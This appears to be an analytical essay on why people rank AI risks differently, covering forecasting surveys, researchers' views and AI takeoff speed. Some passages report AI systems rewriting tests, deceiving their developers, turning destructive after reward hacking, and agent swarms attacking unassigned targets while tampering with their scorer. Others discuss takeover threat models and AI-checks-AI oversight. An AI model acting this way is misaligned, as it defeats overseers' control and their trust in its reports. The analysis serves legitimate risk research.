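| Humans or AI cause the population to fall by more than half, without extinction | 5% | 1% |
| Very low well-being, mainly because humans use AI to do great harm | 2% | 4% |
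| Very low well-being, mainly because of AI without human direction | 1% | 2.5% |

The concerned group thought AI itself was by far the most likely cause of extinction. It put intentional extinction by AI at 12%, 24 times its figure for intentional extinction by humans using AI. The skeptics thought human misuse was slightly more likely, although all three of their extinction figures are tiny. The two groups also rank these causes differently for the bad outcomes as a whole. Leaving out the row that mixes the two causes, the concerned group's medians add up to 16% for harm from AI itself and 2.5% for harm from people using it, while the skeptics' medians add up to about 2.5% and 4%. Adding medians is crude, since the median answers to different questions can come from different people, but the contrast is large enough to hold despite that.

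The people who worry most about misaligned AI rank it first, as the single-crux hypothesis predicts, but the first row doesn't fit the hypothesis. There, the concerned group's figure for extinction through deliberate misuse is about 18 times the skeptics' figure. The argument for the hypothesis assumes that a terrorist's obedient AI is equally dangerous however hard it was to make it obedient. If the groups disagreed only about alignment, their figures for misuse would therefore be nearly the same. The skeptics' would be slightly higher, because they think an AI takeover is less likely to happen before anyone can misuse AI.

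The groups must therefore also disagree about something else, such as how quickly AI will become powerful or how hard it is to kill everyone. Skeptics repeatedly said that killing everyone would be hard. That belief lowers their estimates of extinction risk from both a misaligned AI and a human with a virus, and it has nothing to do with alignment.

The row on human use of AI and low well-being is also a poor fit. The skeptics' 4% is twice the concerned group's 2%, but the smaller chance of a takeover would justify a difference of less than a fifth. The skeptics rate this outcome the most probable of the six bad ones. Rosenberg and colleagues' example of it is a global surveillance state, so it is the closest outcome in the survey to power concentration. The row on low well-being caused by AI is broader still. It covers misalignment, accidents and the decentralized effects of AI on society,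 so it gives no separate estimate of structural risk.

### Four long-run disagreements

Since the questions about 2030 explained so little, Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for differences in what the groups expected later. They name four that drive much of the disagreement:

- how long it will take until AI is far more capable than humans in every relevant domain;
- how commonly AI systems will develop goals that might lead to human extinction;
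- whether killing all living humans would remain difficult even for an advanced AI;
- how adequately society will respond to the dangers.

Only the second is close to alignment difficulty, and it also depends on whether AI systems have goals of their own. In the model *m* = *g* × *d* × *t*, it affects *g* and *d*. The difficulty of killing everyone mostly affects *t*, the chance that a misaligned system succeeds, and society's response could change all three factors. Skeptics gave reasons for low risk that involved all three, so a low *d* was only one reason for their low estimates.

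Both groups expected powerful AI this century, but they disagreed about how soon it would displace humans as the main force that determines the future. The skeptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at cognitive work in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The median concerned participant expected AI to have displaced humans by 2045, and the median skeptic by 2450. Three of the eleven skeptics said this would never happen. The skeptics expected a long tail of important tasks that still needed people, slow progress in robotics, and delays in putting the technology to use. They also gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, while the concerned group gave 4%.

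This difference in timing explains much of the gap in risk. The next table shows the median chance that at least one of the six bad outcomes happens in each period.

| Period | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

Over a thousand years, the groups are much closer, at 40% and 30%. Part of the convergence comes from counting more kinds of harm, which narrows the ratio between their pre-2100 estimates from 250:1 to about 5:1. A skeptic who thinks a disaster in the 2300s is quite likely may believe that alignment is hard but that people have a long time to work on it.

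### Disagreements that go beyond AI

Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that many of the differences had little to do with AI itself. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The skeptics thought it was the claim that a species that has lasted hundreds of thousands of years would be gone by 2100. The concerned group thought it was the claim that humans would survive alongside something smarter, given that humans drove many large mammals extinct on most continents. *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*, a short account of an interview with Karger by the careers organization 80,000 Hours, adds that skeptics tend to see the world as more resilient, and that the groups differ on how well humanity can coordinate.

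A concerned participant with the alias Teshi described the split most clearly. Skeptics multiply the probabilities of the things that must go wrong for humans to die out, while Teshi's side multiplies the probabilities of the things that must go right for humans to survive. If there are five steps and each has a 50% chance, the first method gives about a 3% chance of extinction and the second gives about a 3% chance of survival. Two people could agree on those odds and still reach opposite conclusions, because they disagree about what happens by default. The formula *m* = *g* × *d* × *t* is a list of things that must go wrong, so it leans towards the skeptics' way of thinking whatever numbers are used.

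The groups also trusted different people. The most informative question for the skeptics was whether the median superforecaster would put the risk at 5% or more by 2030. Among questions that would be answered by 2030, the most informative for the concerned group was whether the five named alignment researchers would become less worried. The concerned group gave some weight to the superforecasters, but the median skeptic gave none to the alignment researchers. "They seem to think very differently to me," a skeptic with the alias Gus wrote. Rosenberg and colleagues don't think this is simple deference, because if people whose reasoning you trust have changed their minds, they have probably seen something that would change yours.

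Participants wouldn't necessarily agree on what new evidence meant. If evaluators found that models could replicate and evade shutdown, Gus's risk estimate would rise from 0.5% to 5%, because the finding would suggest that developers were building autonomous systems that are difficult to control. The estimate of Ume, a concerned participant, would fall from 60% to 3%. Ume reasoned that a misaligned system with these abilities would probably be clever enough to hide them, so a system that showed them openly was probably aligned. If the world economy grew by more than 15% in a single year before 2070, ten of the 22 participants would be more worried about AI, eight would be less worried and four wouldn't change their estimates.

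Distrust of long theoretical arguments probably leads some skeptics to doubt that alignment is hard. But it also makes them doubt that AI will take off quickly or that anyone could kill every human, so it would lower several of their estimates at once. Their views on alignment difficulty would then correlate with their risk rankings without being the only thing that determines them. Treating this distrust as disagreement about alignment would therefore not be enough to support the single-crux hypothesis.

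### What a better survey would ask

The tournament and the collaboration's main question both measure total risk, so someone who answers 20% could be thinking of misaligned AI, engineered viruses or both. Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett avoided this problem in a 2021 survey of researchers by asking them to suppose that an AI catastrophe had happened and to say how likely each of several causes was. The answers show how people rank the causes, even if they disagree about the total risk. If one person gives takeover 20% and misuse 5%, while another gives them 0.4% and 0.1%, their estimates differ by a factor of fifty, but both would say that takeover was four times as likely as misuse to have been the cause.

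A question like that shows how people rank the risks but not why. To test whether their disagreements come down to how hard alignment is, a survey would also have to ask the same people how hard they think alignment is, and how they would rank the risks if they turned out to be wrong about that. FRI's alignment question came close, but it asked how total risk would change, not how the ranking would. FRI also asked only 22 people, chosen because they disagreed, in the spring of 2023. Their answers reflect how they reasoned about AI shortly after GPT-4 appeared, and they might answer differently about the much more capable systems released since.

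## Do people who agree about alignment difficulty rank the risks alike?

Without a survey that asks the same people how hard alignment is and which AI danger worries them most, the best evidence is the published writing of several people who work on AI risk and have addressed both questions. If disagreements over risk rankings come down to how hard alignment is, people who agree about the difficulty should also worry most about the same danger, as long as they mean the same things by their terms. The comparisons are rough because few of these people give numbers.

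### Four people who think alignment is tractable

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist with posts at Harvard and OpenAI, doesn't think anyone has solved alignment. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Barak (2026) writes that current models can be dishonest, ignore instructions and cheat on their tasks. But he calls their misalignment "bounded", because the failures are still related to the task. A model told to make a program pass its tests might rewrite the tests, but it doesn't pretend to fix the program while secretly working on an unrelated goal.

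This matters to Barak because it lets people use AI to supervise AI. A model that checks another's work may miss things, but it won't secretly side with that model in pursuit of a shared agenda. More checkers and better instructions then catch more failures, and the checker can even be stronger than the model it checks. Extra checkers would be useless if every model were secretly on the same side.

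Barak accepts that scheming might still emerge in more capable systems. Because developers increasingly use AI to build the next AI, he treats misalignment as a quantity that changes continuously, and he thinks it would take a remarkable coincidence for it to stay constant. To illustrate with invented numbers, if misalignment fell by 20% each generation, about a tenth would be left after ten generations, but if it rose by 20%, there would be about six times as much. Barak is optimistic that developers can make it shrink, and he thinks this will take "execution and investment rather than new discoveries", though he says that remains to be seen.

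He then asks what the most likely cause would be if the arrival of AGI went very badly in the next decade or so. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett asked this kind of question in their survey. He considers catastrophic misuse, loss of control to AI, concentration of power among a few people, a global shift towards authoritarian countries, and a "hot mess" in which many things go wrong together. He guesses that the hot mess is the most likely.

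In Barak's example, job losses turn the public against AI and slow the construction of datacenters. Computing power runs short, and companies save it for their richest clients. After terrorists carry out an attack with AI's help, the US government panics and restricts all new models, so the best systems are available only inside the labs and for national security. China starts a secret programme of its own. Eventually one side believes it has a temporary lead and strikes first. Barak compares this to the First World War, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe did in their account of structural risk, which is the closest match among the sources defined earlier. Misuse and misalignment also contribute to the disaster, the latter because people learn how powerful the secret systems are when some of those systems act without authority.

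Barak also says he is particularly concerned about concentration of power, which is consistent with his guess because the concern isn't about probability. He has a moral objection to living under a small group of unelected people, even if everyone is well off. He also has a practical reason, which is that many popular remedies for other risks, such as restricting advanced AI to a few trusted parties, would make this one worse. His list of what to do starts with technical safety and alignment, which he thinks would help in nearly all of his scenarios. So Barak gives different answers to which cause is most likely, which one to avoid making worse, and where to work first.

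Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had a similar view of difficulty in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays he published in 2024. He thought controlling systems much smarter than people was an unsolved but solvable problem, though it could go badly wrong if AI progress suddenly accelerated. Much of his argument was about a different danger, that China or another dictatorship would build superintelligence first and gain a decisive military advantage. He wanted American labs to guard their secrets far more closely and expected the government to end up running the effort to build superintelligence.

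Barak also wants democracies to keep their lead over China. But in his example, reserving the best AI for labs and national security is one of the steps towards disaster, whereas Aschenbrenner sees secrecy and state control as part of the solution. This difference comes from their disagreement about whether a foreign dictatorship or a closed group at home is the greater threat, not from their views on alignment.

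Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope are more optimistic than either. In their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control*, they argued that developers have advantages over an AI system that nobody has over another person. Developers can read and change every number in the network, choose all of its training data, and run it through the same situation as often as they like. Each generation of controllable AI can help control the next. They concluded that takeover was a tail risk and not the main danger in the world.

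The hypothesis predicts that people who think alignment is tractable won't treat misalignment as the main danger, and none of the four does. But they disagree about what the main danger is. The illustrative model had the same limitation, because alignment difficulty could move takeover up or down the list but didn't affect the order of the human risks.

### Two people in the middle

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026 that he doesn't accept that misalignment is inevitable, or even probable from first principles, but he calls it a real risk that is "not trivial to address". He thinks arguments that AI will inevitably seek power assume that a model single-mindedly pursues one narrow goal. Anthropic's research suggests to him that models are much messier, with a wide range of humanlike motivations inherited from the text they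 learn from.

This messiness also creates dangers. In one experiment, training data led Claude, Anthropic's model, to believe that Anthropic was evil, and it then deceived the company's employees. In another, Claude cheated in training after being told not to, apparently concluded that it was a bad person, and became destructive in other ways. The researchers fixed this by telling it that it was welcome to cheat. Amodei thinks this shows how strange the psychology of these models is, and he expects many similar problems that nobody has found. He is still optimistic that better training, tools for looking inside models, monitoring and new laws can together deal with them.

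He worries about terrorists misusing AI to cause destruction, particularly with biological weapons, but he says people should worry "likely substantially more" about governments or other powerful groups misusing it to seize power. AI would free dictators from relying on people who might refuse an order. And because each generation of AI helps build the next, whoever is ahead may be able to widen their lead and become hard to catch.

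Amodei never says how power concentration or misuse compares with misalignment. He discusses misuse for destruction on the assumption that misalignment has been solved, much as the illustrative model counts misuse only in worlds without a takeover. In the model, alignment difficulty therefore can't settle the comparison he does make, between power concentration and misuse. His optimism about alignment and his remark that AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies him suggest that he would rank seizure of power first, but that is an inference.

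His emphasis shifted over the year. In January he called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", because authoritarian countries would carry on. In September he called on companies to slow down. His list of the main risks in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) starts with loss of control, followed by cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption. Seizure of power isn't on the list, although he still warns against leaving AI to authoritarian powers.

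Singh (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* that Amodei changed his mind partly because AI had begun to speed up its own development. The other reason was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody told them to attack and tried to compromise the system scoring them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet.

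The agents' tampering with the scoring system fits Barak's idea of bounded misalignment, because they were still trying to do well on their task, though in a way nobody wanted. Their cooperation is more worrying, but agents with the same task have an obvious reason to work together. The incident would be stronger evidence against Barak's idea if a model with the separate job of monitoring them had joined in.

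Amodei's change of emphasis gives the hypothesis some support, since he became more concerned about losing control of AI after seeing new evidence of misalignment. But AI progress had also sped up, so it is impossible to say how much of the change came from his view of alignment.

In 2023, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, gave an overall 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly ruin its future within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labor obsolete. His estimates, listed in the forum post *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model*, are useful as history, though he warned at the time that they were rough guesses that varied from day to day.

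| How humanity's future is ruined | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI that humans build takes over | 15% |
| That AI doesn't take over, but smarter AI that it builds does | 7% |
| Most people die for other reasons, such as war or terrorism | 9% |
| Some other failure, such as a permanent dystopia or unwise commitments | 15% |

Takeover, at 22%, is the largest of the three main causes, but the other two add up to 24%, so it ranks first only when compared with each of them separately. For what kills most people within those ten years, takeover is only slightly ahead, at 11% against 9% for everything else. His list also has no separate figure for a human dictatorship, which is only one of the possibilities in the last row.

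Christiano thought it was unclear how hard alignment would be, and he didn't find confidence in either direction convincing. If nobody tried to prevent a takeover, he would have raised his estimate of its probability from 15% to about 50%, although he doubted that "no effort" was a fully coherent scenario. At 50%, takeover would be at least as likely as all the other outcomes combined, so his ranking could change without any change in his view of the technical problem.

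In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects the idea that AI has a fixed probability of disaster. He writes that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully developers train it, how well they can see inside it, and whether they are willing or required to hold it back. Both he and Christiano are uncertain about alignment, but their views are hard to compare because Christiano estimated what he thought would happen, including people's efforts to prevent disaster, while Amodei mostly argues about what people should do.

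### Pessimists who put something else first

In the illustrative model, anyone who puts the chance of takeover above 50% has to rank it first, as Yudkowsky and Soares do. A pessimist who ranks another risk first must therefore put the chance of takeover at 50% or lower but still think humanity will probably fail. Andrew Critch, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who used to work at MIRI, is an example.

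Critch (2024), in *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, gives humanity about a 15% chance of surviving the development of AI. He sees about a 35% chance that people lose control of one of the first few AGI systems and die out as a result, and a further 50% chance that they keep control at first but gradually cede the Earth to AI and die out by around 2050. He calls the second scenario industrial dehumanization, and he confirmed in reply to a question that the two figures don't overlap.

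In Critch's account, AI first automates the industries that a purely machine economy would need, such as mining, manufacturing and energy. Once those industries can supply one another, the economy no longer needs people as workers or customers. People then die from pollution, the loss of resources, war or a combination of these. He thinks this could happen because between 1% and 10% of people will accept it, and these people will grow more powerful as the process goes on. He has heard AI developers say that humanity should give way to AI, and he thinks more than 1% of them, perhaps as many as 10%, are comfortable with human extinction.

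Better alignment techniques wouldn't prevent industrial dehumanization, because the AI might be perfectly obedient to people who don't care whether humanity survives. Critch started a healthcare company because he wants to protect industries that exist to serve humans. He still spends a day or more each week on the problem of controlling AI, but he thinks that problem gets much more attention than it used to, while the danger that comes after it gets too little. So he ranks industrial dehumanization first, both by probability and by where he thinks his own work will do the most good.

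The weakest part of the argument is the claim about what people want, which rests on Critch's conversations with hundreds of colleagues, who are not a random sample even of AI developers. One commenter argued that most economic and political power belongs to people who would strongly oppose human extinction. If that is right, the difficulty is getting them to see the danger in time, and AI that helps people reason and agree could help a lot. Critch's argument requires the minority to gain enough of an advantage to overcome everyone else, and his figures don't show that it would.

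Another commenter doubted that extinction would be so slow, arguing that if AI could run an economy without people, somebody would probably use it to kill everyone first, deliberately or by accident. Critch agreed that loss of control was the more likely cause of any extinction by 2035, but he was also counting slower extinctions, up to 2050. Part of the disagreement may be about labels, since his causes of death include armed conflict, and someone else might classify a war fought with obedient AI as misuse.

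Jan Kulveit and colleagues made a related argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), but theirs doesn't depend on anyone welcoming extinction. Governments, companies and cultures have mostly served people because they needed people to work, pay taxes, fight and take part. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want, and competition pushes them to rely on AI even more. People could lose influence this way even if no AI system seizes power and each one does exactly what its user asks.

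Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, may be a pessimist about alignment who ranks loss of control and human power grabs about equally. He is worried enough about losing control to work on AI that has no goals of its own, and he has repeatedly warned that a small group could use advanced AI to take power permanently. The equal ranking is an inference from how much attention he gives to both.

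### If Critch and Christiano exchanged beliefs

Critch thought a takeover was more likely than Christiano did, at 35% against 22%, but he ranked it second among the risks, while Christiano ranked it first.

The illustrative model's formulas separate the chance of takeover from the chance of another disaster if there is no takeover. Critch gives industrial dehumanization 50 of the 65 percentage points left after subtracting loss of control, or 77%. For Christiano, the closest equivalent is the last row of his list, which has 15 of the 78 points left after subtracting takeover, or 19%. Each cell in the next table gives the probability of takeover, then the probability of the other disaster.

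| | Other disaster 19% likely without takeover (Christiano) | Other disaster 77% likely without takeover (Critch) |
|---|---|---|
| **Takeover 22% likely (Christiano)** | 22%, 15% | 22%, 60% |
| **Takeover 35% likely (Critch)** | 35%, 12.5% | 35%, 50% |

If the two exchanged their beliefs about takeover, neither would change his ranking, but both would if they exchanged their beliefs about what happens without one. The test is biased in favor of the single-crux hypothesis, because a belief about takeover includes more than a belief about alignment difficulty.

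The comparison is imperfect because Critch counts only extinction, while Christiano also counts takeovers that leave many people alive. The result also depends on comparing takeover with only the larger of Christiano's two alternatives. If the two are combined, his estimates are nearly tied, at 22% for takeover and 24% for the rest, and Critch's higher estimate would put takeover ahead, 35% to 20%. So a belief about takeover can still decide the order when the risks are close.

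By the same arithmetic, if somebody solved alignment, there were no takeovers and nothing else changed, Christiano's estimate of total risk would fall from 46% to about 31%, and Critch's from 85% to 77%. Both falls are proportionally much smaller than the one the concerned group in the Forecasting Research Institute's study expected from an alignment solution, although that study covered a narrower set of disasters. A survey of total risk alone would put Critch close to Yudkowsky and Soares, even though he would still expect humanity to die out after a technical solution.

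### Do they mean the same thing by "alignment"?

Barak gives the example of a government that replaces its tax inspectors with AI and orders the AI to go after its political opponents. He worries that such systems would never leak, resign or report the abuse. If the AI does as it is told, is it aligned?

It is, in the sense of obedience. Barak thinks it would be a mistake to rely on the AI's character to stop an abuse like this. He doesn't want an AI to decide for itself when to leak secrets, and he doubts that it would know enough to judge, since a model in a classified setting can't follow the news outside it. He would rather give courts, legislatures and journalists their own strong AI to monitor the government.

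Anthropic has a more ambitious target. It trains Claude on a written constitution that describes the values and character it should have, and Barak notes that the document includes a section on avoiding harmful concentrations of power. An AI that fully met this standard might refuse an order to help with a coup. Alignment would then make a coup harder as well as an AI takeover, which contradicts the premise that the harm people do with obedient AI is unrelated to how hard the AI was to align. Amodei doesn't rely on this, though. His main defenses against seizure of power are controls on chip exports, stronger democracies, legal limits, international taboos and scrutiny of AI companies.

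Barak and Amodei both think that developers can succeed at alignment, but they would count different things as success, so they only partly agree about its difficulty. Barak and Aschenbrenner are a better comparison because both are mainly concerned with whether people can control the systems they build. They still worry most about different human dangers, and that disagreement is harder to explain as a misunderstanding about words.

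Under the broadest definition, AI is aligned only if its overall effect is to keep humanity alive and in charge. Critch himself says that the systems in his second scenario might not be "aligned with humanity", even though they obey their users. By this definition, his entire 85% counts as misalignment risk, and he ranks misalignment first after all. The same goes for Kulveit and colleagues. But then the question of how hard alignment is would also cover how economies compete and what voters will tolerate, and almost any disagreement about AI risk would count as a disagreement about alignment.

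Comparing Critch and Christiano doesn't require that redefinition, because both separate AI escaping human control from what goes wrong afterwards. They draw that distinction in roughly the same place but disagree about how dangerous the world is afterwards.

The table summarizes the positions. "Inferred" marks a view that the person doesn't state directly.

| | How hard is alignment? | What comes first? | First in what sense? | Main reason |
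|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barak | Unsolved, but mostly a matter of execution and investment | A mix of causes | Most likely cause if AI goes badly | Smaller shocks add up |
| Aschenbrenner | Unsolved but solvable | Victory by a dictatorship (inferred) | Expected loss (inferred) | Superintelligence would be militarily decisive |
| Belrose and Pope | Easy | Something other than takeover | Probability | Developers can inspect and reshape AI |
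| Amodei | A serious problem that people can address | Seizure of power (inferred; stated only in comparison with misuse for destruction) | Degree of worry | AI frees rulers from needing people's cooperation |
| Christiano | Very uncertain | AI takeover, if compared with each alternative separately | Probability | Takeover remains fairly likely despite efforts to prevent it |
| Critch | Obedience is achievable, but far from certain (inferred) | Industrial dehumanization | Probability and value of extra work | Obedient AI can serve people who accept extinction |
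| Kulveit and colleagues | Not the deciding question (inferred) | Gradual loss of human influence (inferred) | Neglected danger (inferred) | Institutions stop needing people |

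## Does the expected speed of AI progress change the ranking?

In the Forecasting Research Institute's study, the two groups' median dates for AI to displace humans were about 400 years apart. A gap that wide could make people rank the risks differently even if they agreed about alignment.

"Speed" can mean three things here. The pace of AI research is how quickly each new model improves on the last. Takeoff speed is how fast AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it. Adoption speed is how quickly companies, armies and governments put AI to work. A laboratory could get from human-level AI to systems far beyond it in a few months, when most businesses had barely begun to use AI. Research could also stall while businesses and governments took twenty years to adopt existing systems.

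Takeoff speed most directly affects the risks of AI takeover and power concentration. Adoption speed matters more for the dangers described by Critch and by Kulveit and colleagues, because in those accounts people lose their influence only once machines run the mines, factories and offices.

### The same alignment problem at three speeds

Suppose a developer finds out after four months that a model has been hiding its goals. If the model is still only a capable assistant, he can shut it down and retrain it. If it became far more capable than its overseers during those four months, he is too late. The model was equally likely to be misaligned in both cases. In the illustrative model, speed therefore raises *t*, the chance that misaligned systems succeed in taking control, even if *d*, the chance that they are misaligned, stays the same. (Speed may raise *d* too, but the calculation below leaves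 that out.)

Speed also raises *p*, the chance of power concentration in a world without a takeover, because it makes a lead more valuable. If one company is six months ahead and AI makes its research ten times as fast, it can make progress that would once have taken five years before its rival gets the same boost. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, expect acceleration to have both effects. They add that laws and regulators might lag behind, and that political elites could use the resulting temporary spike in their power to capture institutions.

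The table keeps *d* at 0.3 and changes only *t* and *p*.

| Takeoff | *t* | *p* | AI takeover | Power concentration | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.2 | 0.03 | 4.8% | 2.9% | 5.7% |
| Baseline | 0.5 | 0.10 | 12% | 8.8% | 5.3% |
| Fast | 0.8 | 0.25 | 19.2% | 20.2% | 4.8% |

Misuse is the most probable risk if takeoff is slow, takeover in the baseline case, and power concentration if takeoff is fast. Three people with identical views on alignment could therefore each rank a different risk first because they expect different takeoff speeds, which couldn't happen if disagreements over rankings came down only to how hard alignment is.

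The order in the fast case depends on *p* rising proportionally more than *t*. If speed raised only *t*, takeover would be 19.2% and power concentration 8.1%. If it raised only *p*, takeover would be 12% and power concentration 22%. So two people who both expect a fast takeoff can still disagree about which danger it makes worse.

At every speed, alignment difficulty affects which risk ranks first, but the threshold varies. Takeover ranks first once *d* passes about 0.23 in the baseline, 0.31 in the fast case and 0.35 in the slow one. The slow case probably understates misuse risk, since a long takeoff means more years in which AI can help a terrorist but can't yet take over.

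### Christiano and Yudkowsky on takeoff

Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* traces the argument about takeoff speed to a 2008 debate between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson expected AI to resemble the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions, with each invention leading to the next over decades, while Yudkowsky expected a far more abrupt change.

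Christiano defended a gradual takeoff in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. He counted takeoff as slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. At 3% growth a year, doubling takes about 23 years, so even Christiano's "slow" takeoff would involve faster growth than the world has ever seen. The slow row in the table describes much slower change than that.

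Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) argued about the essay in a live text discussion. One of the essay's headings was "Slower takeoff means faster progress", by which Christiano meant that if takeoff is gradual, AI systems weaker than superintelligence will already have transformed the world by the time superintelligence arrives. Yudkowsky called the heading disingenuous, because people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect AI's large effects to come later in calendar time, and earlier only relative to superintelligence.

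The time between those large effects and superintelligence matters more for ranking the risks than the calendar date does. That interval determines how much warning people get, and whether they have powerful, obedient AI to help them when a dangerous system appears.

Yudkowsky cited small startups that succeed where large companies fail as evidence that progress can be sudden. Christiano replied that startups that make rapid, unpredictable progress towards a technological goal are rare and account for a very small share of technological progress. Neither could show how well such examples apply to AI systems that do research.

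Christiano predicted only that the performance of AI systems would improve fairly continuously and predictably, not that the risk would grow gradually. A group of AI systems could improve a little each month and still attempt a takeover all at once, on the first day it was likely to work. In his 2023 estimates, Christiano ranked takeover above each alternative taken separately, and Yudkowsky also ranks it first. Their long disagreement about speed changed how likely they thought a takeover was, but it didn't change which risk they ranked first.

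### Can AI research speed itself up?

The main argument for a sudden takeoff is that AI will automate AI research. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion*, describe how this could work without additional chips. AI systems that do research find better algorithms, which produce better AI systems, and these find still better algorithms. Discoveries get harder to make as researchers use up the easy ones, but Eth and Davidson conclude from past rates of algorithmic progress that the feedback could outweigh the growing difficulty.

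They consider two further obstacles. Training a new system from scratch takes months, and testing ideas often requires a lot of computing power. They think workarounds are possible, partly because better algorithms have made both training runs and experiments more efficient in the past.

Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists and AI researchers, turned the argument into a condition that people can check against data. AI progress keeps accelerating without any growth in outside inputs, such as human researchers and computing power, if:

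return to research × research effort gained per unit of AI capability × capability gained from better algorithms > 1

They estimate the first term at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have each roughly tripled every year. They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, and on that scale the third term is about 6.5. The middle term must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that a model scoring one point higher would have to add more than about 15% to a developer's research effort.

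To see how close developers were to self-sustaining acceleration, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assumed AI gave engineers no clear benefit at the start of that period. By 2026, surveyed Anthropic staff said AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which puts the whole product at a little under 0.6. At that strength, the feedback speeds up research but can't sustain the acceleration.

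Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. But they also think each new point is worth more than the last, so an average over 16 points may hide a recent rise. To reach the threshold over those 16 points, staff would have had to become at least about ten times as productive.

Even a self-sustaining acceleration might be narrow. AI could become very good at programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and improve much less at work that takes judgment. That might give one company an enormous lead in software, but a system with poor judgment would have more trouble taking over the world and keeping control of it. So a narrow acceleration could raise *p* more than *t*.

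### *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology*

Two widely read works from April 2025 disagree about how the three speeds are connected. One is *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project. According to Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025), AI agents in the scenario become better than humans at virtually every task within two years, and the United States and China enter an arms race. Progress speeds up sharply once AI automates AI research, so the decisive events can happen inside a few companies before most of the economy has changed.

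In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread the way electricity and the internet did. They think developers can't build an AI that matches top humans at nearly everything by working only in a laboratory, because it would have to learn from use in the real world. The speed of adoption would then limit the other two speeds. They think this would make harms such as inequality, mass surveillance and concentrated power matter far more than the catastrophes that worry the *AI 2027* team.

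The two teams later wrote a joint essay in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, and agreed about more than they had expected. They all thought that AI would probably match expert humans on most existing benchmarks within a few years but could still fail at booking a flight in 2029. None of them expected AI as capable as top humans across the board before 2029. Kokotajlo's median date was 2030, and his co-authors Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland gave 2033 and 2035. When *AI 2027* came out, their medians were 2028, 2031 and 2031, all later than the year in its title.

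They also agreed that alignment was unsolved, that AI systems would continue to be misaligned in ways tests often miss, and that nobody should give these systems enough power to cause a catastrophe. But Narayanan and Kapoor expect other kinds of control to help manage the effects of AI, while the *AI 2027* team expects those controls to fail once systems are far more capable than people.

This is evidence against the single-crux hypothesis, though it isn't conclusive. The teams agree about alignment in existing systems, but they might disagree about how hard it would be to align a superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor have less reason to form a view on that question, since they don't expect superintelligence soon.

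Speed looks like a crux in the strict sense for Narayanan and Kapoor. They accept that if AI this capable arrived and spread within a decade, the world would not be normal and their view would have failed. They also say they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself. Both teams think a secret intelligence explosion, in which a company's AI improved rapidly out of public view, would be dangerous and possibly catastrophic.

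### The evidence from 2026

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest outside look at the pace of AI research inside a company. METR's evaluators spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI, which was mainly assisting researchers rather than working on its own. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports METR's tentative estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration.

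Anthropic's earlier estimates were below a doubling. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that the company estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times when it released Claude Opus 5.5 in September. A later estimate, published with Claude Haiku 5.5, was 1.7 times. METR got 1.9 times on the same kind of index because METR included models that Anthropic hadn't released.

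A doubling in the speed of AI progress matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats it as a threshold. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company has crossed it when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. Anthropic said in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, thinks it already has.

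Cotra also estimates how much more productive researchers must become for AI progress to double in speed. Progress comes from training compute as well as better software, so software must improve two to three times as fast. Software improvements in turn depend on both researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labor must become four to nine times as productive. She guesses about ten times, because researchers have already used up the easier discoveries.

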